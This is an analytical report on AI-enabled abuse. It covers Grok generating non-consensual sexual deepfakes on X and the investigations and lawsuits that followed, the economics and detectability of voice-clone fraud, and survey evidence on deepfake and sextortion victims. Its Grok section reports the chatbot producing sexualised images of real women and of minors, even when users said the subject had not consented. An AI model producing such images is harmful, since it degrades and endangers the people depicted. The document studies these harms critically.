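Many people already wanted sexual deepfakes before Grok could make them. The nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tracked averaged nearly 15 million visitors every 11 days that winter. Visits don't show how many images were made, but many of the people who turned to Grok could have come from a market of that size. X also already carried such material from other sources. Marsh quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

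On this view, Grok mainly revealed demand by making sexual deepfakes free and almost effortless to create. Someone who would never have searched for a nudify app might still ask Grok for a deepfake by typing a few words under a photograph.

People made these requests in public, under a username, sometimes where the woman herself would see the result. Convenience does not explain this, because someone who only wanted the picture would not need an audience. The requests under women's selfies look more like attempts to humiliate the woman or amuse other users, which is harder to do with a private app.

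Public threads also spread the idea, because people who had never thought of asking could see that others had done so, which words had worked and that nothing had happened to those who asked. The New York Times linked a sharp increase in Grok's use to posts by Musk, including a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Musk also laughed at some of the early images and praised X's growth in users, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

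Both explanations are probably right, but there is no good way yet to measure how much each contributed. If Grok had only attracted existing customers of nudify sites, visits to those sites should have dipped in early January and recovered after X's restrictions. The available traffic figures are averages over the whole winter, which would hide such a dip.

### The subscription limit

A fee could deter abuse by putting off people who would do it as a joke but not pay for it, and by tying each account to a means of payment. One second-hand summary of the New York Times' reporting, *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), states that the surge slowed after the limit but did not stop. This is weak evidence for the fee's effect, because X added its technical measures within days and the trend might have faded anyway.

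In its lawsuit, Virginia alleges that users kept making the images after the limit took effect and that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Lefkowitz's audit reached a similar conclusion.

The later sample supports part of this criticism. If X enforced its rule, all 839 users were paying subscribers, so X had income from people to whom Grok was still supplying sexual deepfakes. They may have subscribed for other features, however. X has not published how many people subscribed to get the image tools or what they then asked for, and both are needed to estimate what it earned from the abuse.

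The two views are compatible, because a fee is more likely to deter casual users than people who make dozens of requests. Some people already pay a monthly fee for such pictures on nudify apps. A paywall without an effective filter would therefore reduce the number of offenders but keep the most persistent ones as customers.

### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026, neither the British regulator Ofcom nor the European Commission had fined X over Grok. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its new measures, which Ofcom called "a welcome development". In October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When X faced a possible ban in the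 UK, Musk said the country wanted to suppress free speech, PoliticsHome reported in *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*.

British law gives Ofcom less power over the separate Grok app than over X. The regulator has said current rules limit what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

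The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help more than enforcing the existing ones.

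French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider investigation that includes sexual deepfakes, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

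Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Both states allege that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The total would depend on how the courts count violations. Both states also want the companies to give up any gains from the violations, which could require a court to work out how much the images earned.

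Three teenagers in Tennessee have brought a separate suit. Harrison Dupré reports that abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs to make sexual images of her. In a filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

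The companies blame users for the misuse. They told Rankin that they had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that they act against offenders' accounts and notify the police. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he broke its terms of service by making sexualised deepfakes with Grok, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over alleged sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (2026).

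Virginia argues instead that the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. Some of the later evidence fits the states' account better than the companies'. In many of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users openly asked for clothing to be removed and needed no trick to get past the filters. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). These findings show that the safeguards were weak, but the states would need internal records to establish that the companies kept them weak on purpose.

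## Voice-clone fraud: who is called and who loses money

A fraudster needs a target who has money, unlike someone who wants a sexual deepfake. The fraudster can look for people with savings, or contact so many people that some will have savings. A cloned voice can make the story more convincing, and other AI tools can make each attempt cheaper.

### How the frauds work

In a false family emergency, often called a grandparent scam, someone phones and pretends to be a relative in trouble who needs money at once. Offenders can now clone the real relative's voice. The FBI reports that offenders have begun to imitate close friends and other relatives as well as grandchildren.

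Other callers pretend to be from a bank or a government agency. They often warn that the target's account is at risk and persuade the target to move the money somewhere "safe", according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). Most people have never heard the official's real voice, so a clone is little more convincing than any confident speaker.

A clone is more useful when the target knows the voice slightly, as an employee knows a senior manager's. *Warning*, a 2023 study of whether people can detect fake speech, describes two early cases outside the United States. In 2019, the chief executive of a British firm sent €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary after hearing a clone of his manager's voice. In 2020, a bank manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a company director he had spoken to before. The caller wanted $35 million, and the manager had transferred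 $400,000 before he realised something was wrong.

Offenders use AI-made video or speech of a celebrity or business leader to create fake endorsements of an investment scheme. People who respond join a chat group and then a fake trading platform, which shows them false profits. When they try to withdraw their money, the offenders demand taxes and fees. The FBI says chat tools let offenders quickly generate thousands of differently worded conversations.

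### When an attempt pays

In all of these frauds, an attempt is worth making when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, L is the amount the victim then loses, and c is what the attempt costs the offender.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one call in 1,000 succeeds (p = 0.1%), and that a victim with savings loses $9,000 while one without loses $500. The average call then brings in $9 if the person called has savings and 50 cents if they don't. The table subtracts the cost of the call from these amounts.

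| Cost of a call | Target with savings (L = $9,000) | Target without savings (L = $500) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | gain of $4.00 | loss of $4.50 |
| $0.10 | gain of $8.90 | gain of $0.40 |

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 have savings. If each call costs $5, a fraudster phones only those 1,000 and finds one victim. If each call costs 10 cents, he phones everybody and finds ten victims, nine of them without savings. Those nine lose $4,500 between them, while the one with savings still loses $9,000. People with savings are therefore only a tenth of the victims but lose two-thirds of the money.

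So as attempts get cheaper, fraud is likely to spread to more kinds of people, though most of the money should still come from people with savings. The average loss per victim should fall, in this example from $9,000 to $1,350.

Many frauds are cheap to start but become expensive later. For example, texting thousands of people costs little, but talking to the ones who reply can take weeks. Chat tools reduce that work, which may matter more to fraudsters than cloned voices do.

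The cost per call also depends on how often the offender can reuse a clone. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the recording received $150 and used a service that costs as little as $5 a month. Even over only 10,000 calls, his fee comes to 1.5 cents per call. Fraudsters can reuse a celebrity's voice in the same way, but a family emergency call needs a new clone and some research for each family.

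### How convincing the clones are

Barrington and colleagues used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans and tested the clones on 604 listeners in two experiments.

In one experiment, 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices. (The average for clones was about 80%, the figure that Bengio and colleagues cite.)

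In the other experiment, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook 33% of the real voices for AI-generated ones.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a lower acceptance rate. In the study, 1,290 listeners judged the voices of 100 American public figures and accepted a clone as the real speaker 59% of the time. They accepted two real recordings as the same person only 69% of the time, since people sound different from one interview to the next. So in both studies, listeners accepted a clone roughly 85% as often as a second real recording.

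These listeners mostly heard strangers. In 78% of the judgments that Tang and Groh collected, the listener could not correctly name the first speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people remember the voices of partners and friends much better, so clones of those voices may be less convincing. The fake family emergency is the best-known use of voice cloning, but it may also be the one where it is hardest to convince the listener. But a frightened parent on a bad phone line is listening under worse conditions than a volunteer in an experiment.

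Older people do not seem to be much worse at this task. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of listener age in either experiment, although the average listener was 35 and few can have been over 70.

It is unclear whose voices are easiest to fake. *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* found that people tend to hear two young voices, or two female voices, as the same person, which would help someone imitating a granddaughter. But listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment were more likely to accept male voices than female ones, and the speaker's age made no significant difference.

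### A phishing test on older volunteers

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away personal information. In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, had chatbots write phishing emails and tested nine of them on 108 older volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 18%.

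Someone who clicks on a phishing email has not necessarily lost money. If one in a hundred of the people who clicked went on to lose money, p would be about 0.1%, as in the invented example, and the fraud would be profitable at a cost of a few cents an email. The test had no younger volunteers and no emails written by people, so it cannot show that older people are easier to fool or that chatbots write better phishing emails than fraudsters do.

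### Consent checks in voice-cloning products

Companies that sell voice cloning could make fraud more difficult by checking that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025. With four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio after doing little more than ticking a box to confirm they had the right to. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made this harder.

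More recent evidence suggests that such cloning is still possible. For their 2026 study, Tang and Groh used a commercial product, Cartesia Sonic 3, to clone the voices of all 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts on YouTube. They had approval from an ethics board, but a fraudster could use the same kind of recordings. Cartesia may have given the researchers more freedom than ordinary customers, and a single product provides little evidence about the other companies.

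Tang and Groh also made some clones with CosyVoice 2, an open-weight model that people can use without any consent check. Better checks at the commercial services would therefore deter careless offenders more than determined ones.

### Contact, loss and ruin by age

For 2024, the FTC gives separate figures for Americans aged 60 and over who reported any kind of fraud, who lost money and who lost a large sum.

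| Reports from people aged 60 and over | Number | Share of their reports |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud reports | 421,031 | 100% |
| Lost some money | 109,580 | 26% |
| Lost more than $100,000 | 5,125 | 1.2% |

The 5,125 people in the bottom row lost 68% of the money. Older adults report losing money less often than younger adults, but relative to their numbers in the population, they were nearly twice as likely to report losing more than $100,000.

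Losses from impersonation fraud are similarly uneven among people of all ages. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of this fraud in 2025, with losses totaling $3.5 billion. According to Quartz (2026), about four in five people who reported it lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. If about 200,000 people lost money, their average loss was around $17,500, or 25 times the median.

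The FBI's figures for all internet crime in 2025 allow a comparison between age groups. The averages include complaints from people who lost nothing.

| Age | Complaints | Money lost | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
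| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over filed about 25% of the complaints that gave an age, and they suffered 46% of the losses. If they are a quarter of the population, their targeting ratio is about 1 by complaints and 2.6 by losses. This fits the model's prediction that when attempts are cheap, fraud reaches every age group but most of the money comes from people who have had time to save.

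The difference in typical losses is much smaller than the 18-fold gap in the invented example. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts median losses in 2024 at about $417 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for people in their seventies. The FTC's figure for people aged 80 and over is $1,650, about four times the figure for people in their twenties.

Age affects both the chance that a target loses money (p) and the size of the loss (L), but in opposite directions. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts the FTC's 2025 data for Illinois. Among people aged 19 and under who filed a report, 41.5% had lost money, with a median loss of $129. Among those aged 80 and over, 16% had lost money, with a median loss of $1,500. Multiplying the two figures gives about $54 per report for the younger group and $240 for the older. These values are rough, because people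 report only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the attempts they receive, but they suggest that older people can be more profitable targets even though they are harder to fool.

The larger losses reflect the type of fraud as well as the victim's savings, so L depends on both. Among older adults, the median loss to fraud that began with a phone call was $2,210, compared with $650 for fraud that began on social media, and people aged 80 and over lost far more money through phone calls than through any other kind of contact. Older adults were also five times as likely as younger adults to lose money to fake technical support. They were less likely than younger adults to lose money to investment scams, but they lost more in total to these scams than to any other type of fraud.

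### Why the average loss has not fallen

The prediction about average losses fits the FBI's data poorly. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose by 37% and their losses by 59%, so the average loss per complaint rose by about 16%.

Nearly all of this increase came from investment fraud, where the losses of people aged 60 and over rose from $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Excluding investment fraud, their average loss was about $22,000 in 2024 and $23,000 in 2025. An FTC official likewise attributed part of the 2025 rise in total losses to a sharp increase in reports of losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Fraudsters seem to be contacting more people and taking more from their richest victims, which a model with a fixed L cannot capture.

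There are some signs that fraudsters are contacting people cheaply and in large numbers. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, although a rise this steep may partly reflect a change in how the FBI or the victims classify complaints. Reports to the FTC of government impersonation rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. Such texts have been cheap to send for years, so this increase is not good evidence of AI's effect.

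### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately for 2025, so its figures can't show a trend yet. The table shows the categories closest to the frauds described above. "Business email compromise" is the FBI's term for tricking a firm, by email or phone, into sending a payment.

| AI-related complaints | Number | Money lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
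| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Romance and false friendship, including family emergencies | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,000 |

The FBI puts losses to family emergency scams at just over $5 million, less than 1% of all AI-related losses. It is unclear whether all of those cases involved AI. The amount may be small because families can raise only so much money in an hour, or because each call requires a new voice clone. It may also be low because victims report phone fraud to the local police instead of an internet crime centre.

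Outside investment fraud, the categories in the table add up to $56 million, or 0.3% of all the losses reported to the FBI. Attributing all of this to cloned voices would overstate their share of the recorded losses in those categories, because a complaint about a chatbot-written email gets the same AI label. The true losses could still be much larger, because the label depends on the victim mentioning AI. Volunteers who were listening for fakes missed 39% of them, and someone who believes he has just spoken to his daughter has less reason to be suspicious. Some victims may also report a real voice as AI, since the same volunteers mistook a third of the real voices for AI.

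The crime categories the FBI lists are also incomplete. They cover 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, and the other 40% have no stated type of crime.

The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $112,000 for people aged 60 or over and $28,000 for everyone else. The average loss was $356 in the 355 complaints from people under 18.

The FTC sorts its reports by type of fraud, method of contact and method of payment, none of which identifies a cloned voice. Its age figures also leave out much of the money. Of the $15.9 billion in losses reported in 2025, AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) attributes $4.3 billion to people aged 50 and over and $2.3 billion to younger adults. The other $9.3 billion probably comes from people who gave no age and from FBI complaints, which the FTC has excluded from its age comparisons because the two agencies use different age ranges. Many complaints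 appear in both agencies' data, so their totals cannot be added together.

### Migrants, minority languages and dementia

Some frauds depend on fears that only certain people have. The FBI's *Criminals Impersonate US Health Insurance Providers and Chinese Law Enforcement* (2025) describes calls in Chinese to people living in the United States. The caller claims to work for a health insurer and asks about surgery the target never had. When the target denies having had it, a supposed Chinese police officer takes over, threatens extradition or prosecution in China, and demands a large payment for bail. Some victims also have to keep a video link open so the offenders can watch them around the clock.

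In the model, the threat raises p for people with ties to China, while the need for Chinese-speaking callers raises c. Translation and speech tools could reduce that cost and make it profitable to call smaller language communities, which fraudsters may have ignored so far. This is only a prediction. The warning does not mention AI, and the FBI (2024) had warned about fake Chinese police more than a year earlier. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, has also received multiple reports of such calls, but neither agency's notice gives the number of victims.

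The experiments on cloned voices used English speech, so they do not show how convincing a clone sounds in Cantonese, or to someone listening in a second language.

The closest evidence on people with dementia is from reports that someone else filed for the victim. In 2024 these made up 16% of the FTC's reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with about 2% for people in their thirties. The median loss in such reports was $6,000 for the oldest group, compared with $1,650 for all victims of that age. Some of these victims probably had dementia and could not have filed a report themselves. But relatives are also more likely to discover and report a large loss, which would raise the median even if none of the victims had dementia.

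## Men and boys: victim surveys and financial sextortion

Nearly all the sexual deepfakes that researchers find online depict women. Surveys of the public don't show the same pattern, and in the largest one more men than women said they were victims. Most known child victims of financial sextortion are boys, though offenders seldom seem to use AI-made images for it.

### The ten-country survey

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 16,693 adults that the polling firm YouGov carried out in May and June 2023. Its best-known result is that 2.2% of adults were victims of sexual deepfakes, meaning they said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. Only 1.2% said that someone had made one. The deepfake questions asked only about videos, so they missed the still pictures that most nudify apps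 produce.

| Experience with a deepfake video | Men | Women | Men's rate divided by women's (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone made one | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.2 (1.4–3.6) |
| Someone threatened to share one | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.9 (1.2–3.1) |
| Someone shared one | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 (0.9–2.5) |

Based on the top row, women's targeting ratio is about 0.45, compared with 24 for downloadable models. But that row includes only about 130 men and 60 women. Umbach and colleagues also weighted the combined results by population, so the 1,780 Americans in the sample make up nearly half of the weighted total.

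In Australia, 3.7% of adults had at least one of the three experiences, compared with 3.1% in South Korea, 2.9% in Mexico and 2.3% in the United States. The share was 1.6% in France, 1.4% in Spain, and 1% or less in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Belgium. The paper does not break down the country figures by sex or the deepfake results by age.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) uses the same survey to study a wider range of abuse, including secretly taking, stealing, faking or sharing someone's intimate pictures. About a third of adults under 35 had experienced at least one of these since turning 18, compared with about 13% of those aged 50 and over, who had had many more years in which it could happen. Overall, men (22.7%) and women (22.3%) were about equally likely to have been victims. South Korea was an exception, with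 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reporting abuse.

### Why surveys and online counts disagree

Public collections mostly depict celebrities. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 99% of the deepfakes on pornographic deepfake sites targeted female entertainers. A survey of about 1,600 people per country will include hardly any entertainers, so it largely misses the group for which the imbalance is best documented. This could explain why the gap between women and men is smaller in surveys, but it could not reverse the gap unless most private targets were men. The 4chan requests, which target girlfriends, wives and classmates, suggest that most are not.

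Women may also be less likely to find out, because a blackmailer has to contact the target and someone who makes a deepfake for private use does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have made deepfakes of 500 out of 10,000 women for private use, and that one in ten of these women finds out. Suppose also that blackmailers have used deepfakes against 100 out of 10,000 men, all of whom know. A survey would then find 50 female victims and 100 male ones, although women were five times as likely to be targets.

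Umbach and colleagues likewise suggest that sextortion explains part of the male excess, since blackmailers may never post the material online. Their figures are compatible with this, because as many men reported a threat as reported that someone had made a deepfake. But most victims of image abuse in the survey knew the offender, and almost half named a current or former partner. If online blackmailers accounted for many of the male victims, men should have been more likely than women to name a stranger, and they were not. The answers about offenders cover each victim's most significant experience of any kind of image abuse, so they are only indirect evidence about deepfakes.

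Men and women may also have understood the questions differently. The survey first asked whether anyone had digitally altered an image to show the respondent nude or in a sexual way, and 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said yes. Those who said yes were asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. About one in six of these men and one in nine of these women are counted in the top row of the table. Men were more familiar with deepfakes, so they may have been more willing to call a video a deepfake, and Umbach and colleagues did not count people who were unsure. If women had been as likely as men to answer yes to the later questions, their rate would have been 1.1% instead of 0.7%, which would close almost half of the gap.

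Careless answers distort survey results more when the true rate is low. If 1% of men said yes to everything and no women did, the men's rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%, enough to create the entire gap between men and women. YouGov removed bots and people who answered too fast, and checked written answers by hand, but these checks would not catch every careless respondent.

The survey's other questions provide a rough check on whether careless answers explain the gaps between men and women. Men who said yes to everything would raise the male rate by about one percentage point on every question. The male rate was only 0.6 points higher than the female rate for secret filming or photography and 0.2 points higher for sharing, but 2.8 points higher for altered images. Careless answers could therefore explain the small gap on deepfakes, but probably not the larger one on altered images, unless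 they also hide a higher true rate among women on the other questions.

### A later survey of young Americans

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-country deepfake questions with adults since 2023. The closest later test is Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), which draws on the same survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 as Thorn's deepfake nude figures. Thorn asked respondents whether, before they turned 18, anyone had tried to make them do something by threatening to share a sexual image of them. Among male respondents, 20% said yes, compared with 26% of female respondents. Of all victims, male and female, 14% said the offender had used AI to make a deepfake nude of them.

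Multiplying these figures suggests that offenders threatened about 2.8% of male and 3.6% of female respondents with a deepfake. These are only about 15 male and 23 female victims, too few to show that girls face such threats more often. But the survey doesn't support the idea that males are the main victims of deepfakes, at least among young Americans.

Thorn's results also show how much a survey's design can matter. In its 2023 survey, 6% of children aged 9 to 17 reported sextortion, compared with 20% of those aged 13 to 17 a year later. Thorn believes sextortion has become more common, but notes that the question came at the end of the earlier survey and near the start of the later one. The earlier survey also included younger children.

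### Sexual minorities, disabled people and ethnic minorities

Surveys consistently find higher rates of image abuse among LGBTQ+ people. In the ten-country survey, 38.5% of the 1,675 LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced some form of it, compared with 20.5% of the 14,175 others. LGBTQ+ men and women had similar rates. Threats to share intimate images were also more common among LGBTQ+ respondents, at 26.6% compared with 12.8% of others, according to the website Refractor.

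The samples are too small to support many conclusions about particular groups. Only 93 people in the ten-country survey were non-binary, and Umbach and colleagues did not analyse bisexual people separately. In South Korea, 15% of respondents described themselves as bisexual, compared with 3% to 7% in the other countries. The researchers suggest that the people who agreed to answer may have been unrepresentative.

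In Thorn's survey, 38% of 224 LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced sextortion as minors, compared with 21% of 952 other respondents. Deepfakes do not seem to explain this difference. Only 7% of the 78 LGBTQ+ victims, five or six people, said the offender had made a deepfake, compared with 16% of the 202 other victims.

There is less evidence on disability. Umbach and colleagues cite earlier research by Flynn and others in which disabled people were more likely to report digitally altered sexual images, but they give no results by disability from their own survey.

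The findings on ethnicity conflict. Thorn found similar rates of sextortion among Black (21% of 281), Hispanic (25% of 250) and white (25% of 550) respondents. But Fight the New Drug, a group that campaigns against pornography, describes a US study led by the psychologist Asia Eaton in which Black and Native women faced a much higher risk. Both could be right, because Eaton's study covered the pandemic period and Thorn's covered childhood. Neither result is specific to deepfakes.

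### How financial sextortion works

In a typical case, the offender uses a fake social media account to persuade a boy to send a nude picture, then immediately demands money and threatens to share the picture if he doesn't pay. Offenders increasingly move the conversation to private or encrypted apps, which makes related cases harder to detect and connect. Most offenders do not carry out the threat, but about one in six victims say the offender shared their images or information, according to ConnectSafely's *Sextortion Prevention for Teens*.

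Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025. These include cases where the offender wanted more sexual images instead of money.

The best figures on children come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. It received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026).

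Growth seems to have slowed during 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025) gives 13,842 reports of financial sextortion for the first half of 2024 and 23,593 for the first half of 2025, a rise of 70%. Subtracting these from the yearly totals leaves about 22,000 and 26,500 for the second halves, a rise of about a fifth. Some of the earlier growth may be due to a law passed in 2024 that required companies to report the online enticement of children, the category that includes financial sextortion. Reports of enticement as a whole rose by 158% in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

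### How many of the victims are boys

Boys are the victims in nearly all reported cases. NBC News' *Financial sextortion most often targets teen boys via Instagram* describes a study of NCMEC reports from 2020 to 2023 in which 90% of victims were teenage boys. The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026) says that a UK helpline for children whose sexual images are circulating online received 394 sextortion reports in 2025, 98% of them from boys, mostly aged 14 to 17.

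Thorn's survey also found more male than female victims of financial sextortion, but by a smaller margin. Offenders had demanded money from 36% of the 105 male sextortion victims (about 38) and 13% of the 161 female ones (about 21). These were about 7% of all male respondents and 3.4% of all female respondents, so about two-thirds of the victims of financial sextortion were male. With so few victims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, but 90% is unlikely.

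Differences in reporting may explain the gap between the survey and the official reports. A girl whose former boyfriend demands both money and pictures may be less likely to report it than a boy blackmailed by a stranger, or her case may be recorded in another category. Companies file most of the reports NCMEC receives, and they may more easily recognise a stranger who sends the same messages to hundreds of boys. The survey also counts any demand for money, including demands from people the victim knew offline. Among victims who knew the perpetrator offline, 17% were asked or made to pay.

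### Cases with AI-made images

Most sextortion does not require AI. In Thorn's survey, 44% of victims had knowingly shared the image, whether freely or under pressure. In 44% of cases, the offender had recorded the victim or taken a screenshot without consent. In 23%, the offender had used a picture of someone else and threatened to say it was the victim. Only 13% of victims, about 37 people, said the offender had made a deepfake. Victims could give several answers, so some of the 37 may also have been threatened with real images.

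The 13% covers all sextortion, and the share for financial sextortion could be higher or lower. If it were the same, about 6,500 of NCMEC's 50,000 financial sextortion reports in 2025 would involve a deepfake. This estimate cannot be checked against NCMEC's AI figures, because NCMEC counts AI-related reports separately and does not say how many also involve financial sextortion. Of its 1.5 million AI-related reports that year, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's checks of AI training data and had no usable information about an offender or victim.

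Deepfakes could let blackmailers threaten people who would never send a real picture. But male and female victims were equally likely to report a deepfake, which suggests that the technology has not yet changed the proportion of males and females that blackmailers target.

### Why boys?

In Thorn's survey, offenders demanded additional sexual images from 43% of female victims and 29% of male victims, but demanded money from a larger share of male victims than female victims. Because the threat is the same in both cases and only the offender's gain differs, this is good evidence that extraction demand (for money) and consumption demand (for images) lead to different victims.

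Boys have little money, so a fraudster gains from targeting them only if they are easy to reach and likely to pay. Boys might be easy to deceive because many would welcome sexual attention from a girl they met online. Eaton similarly suggests that adult men may be less selective when dating. But Thorn's survey gives this explanation little support. Nearly equal shares of male and female victims had knowingly shared the image (43% and 42%), and among those who knew the offender only online, 53% of males and 45% of females suspected a false identity. These figures cover only people whom an offender went on to threaten, so we can't tell from them how many boys and girls ignored the first message.

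NCMEC deals only with children, so its reports cannot show that offenders prefer boys to men. Boys may be the youngest victims of a crime aimed at young men in general. In the ten-country survey, 15.7% of men and 13.4% of women said someone had threatened to share their intimate images. The survey's lead researcher, Nicola Henry, suggests that financial scams may explain the higher rate among men, according to Missing Perspectives' *‘Sextortion’*. In South Korea, however, women were twice as likely as men to report such threats.

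Eaton also suggests that men may have spent more time online than women during the pandemic. This greater exposure could raise the number of male victims, but it would not explain why offenders ask boys for money and girls for pictures.

An offender who simply looked for the person with the most to lose from exposure would choose a girl. Among people who had experienced image abuse, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health and twice as likely to suffer other abuse from the same person. Men were more likely to say they were fine with it or found it funny or flattering. Umbach and colleagues link this to a culture that jokes about leaked pictures of men but shames girls. One reason an offender may not ask a girl for money is that he, or someone he trades with, values her pictures more.

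The survey in which men reported milder effects on average is weak evidence of how financial sextortion affects boys, because it covered adults and many kinds of abuse, often by a partner. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after becoming victims of financial sextortion.

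## AI-made harassment of politicians, journalists and campaigners

Harassment meant to humiliate or silence someone can happen without a buyer or payment. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) describes sexualised attacks on women in public roles as designed to undermine their credibility and deter them from taking part.

A sexual deepfake of a politician may be such an attack, or it may be pornography for people who find her attractive.

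### Sexual deepfakes of members of Congress

In early November 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that investigates online disinformation, searched 11 deepfake websites for every member of the US Congress, using formal names, abbreviations and nicknames. It found 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. The group had located the sites by googling phrases such as "deepfake porn" and "deepfake congress", according to USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024).

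Congress is a useful place to calculate a targeting ratio because the population at risk is known. American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* puts the rate for men at one in 386, which implies 386 men and leaves about 149 women among the 535 voting members. The ratio is therefore

(25/149) / (1/386) ≈ 65

The group's own ratio is 70. If it had assumed that women were half of Congress, the ratio would have been only 25, close to the 24 for downloadable models.

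The ratio is very uncertain because the researchers found only one man. A second man would have halved it to about 32. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to several hundred, though even 10 would be a large imbalance.

The number of mentions is less informative. It averages about 1,355 per member, while each of the ten most targeted people on MrDeepFakes appeared in only 400 to 900 videos. Members of Congress are unlikely to be targeted more often than those actresses and singers, so many of the mentions are probably repeats or refer to someone else with the same name. Searching for names in quotation marks reduces false matches but does not eliminate them. False matches may also inflate the ratio. These sites mostly depict women, so a congresswoman is more likely than a congressman to share a name with someone on them.

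Some of the matches were almost certainly genuine. Less than 48 hours after the group warned the members, material targeting 14 of them had disappeared. The group points out that most women could not get such a quick response.

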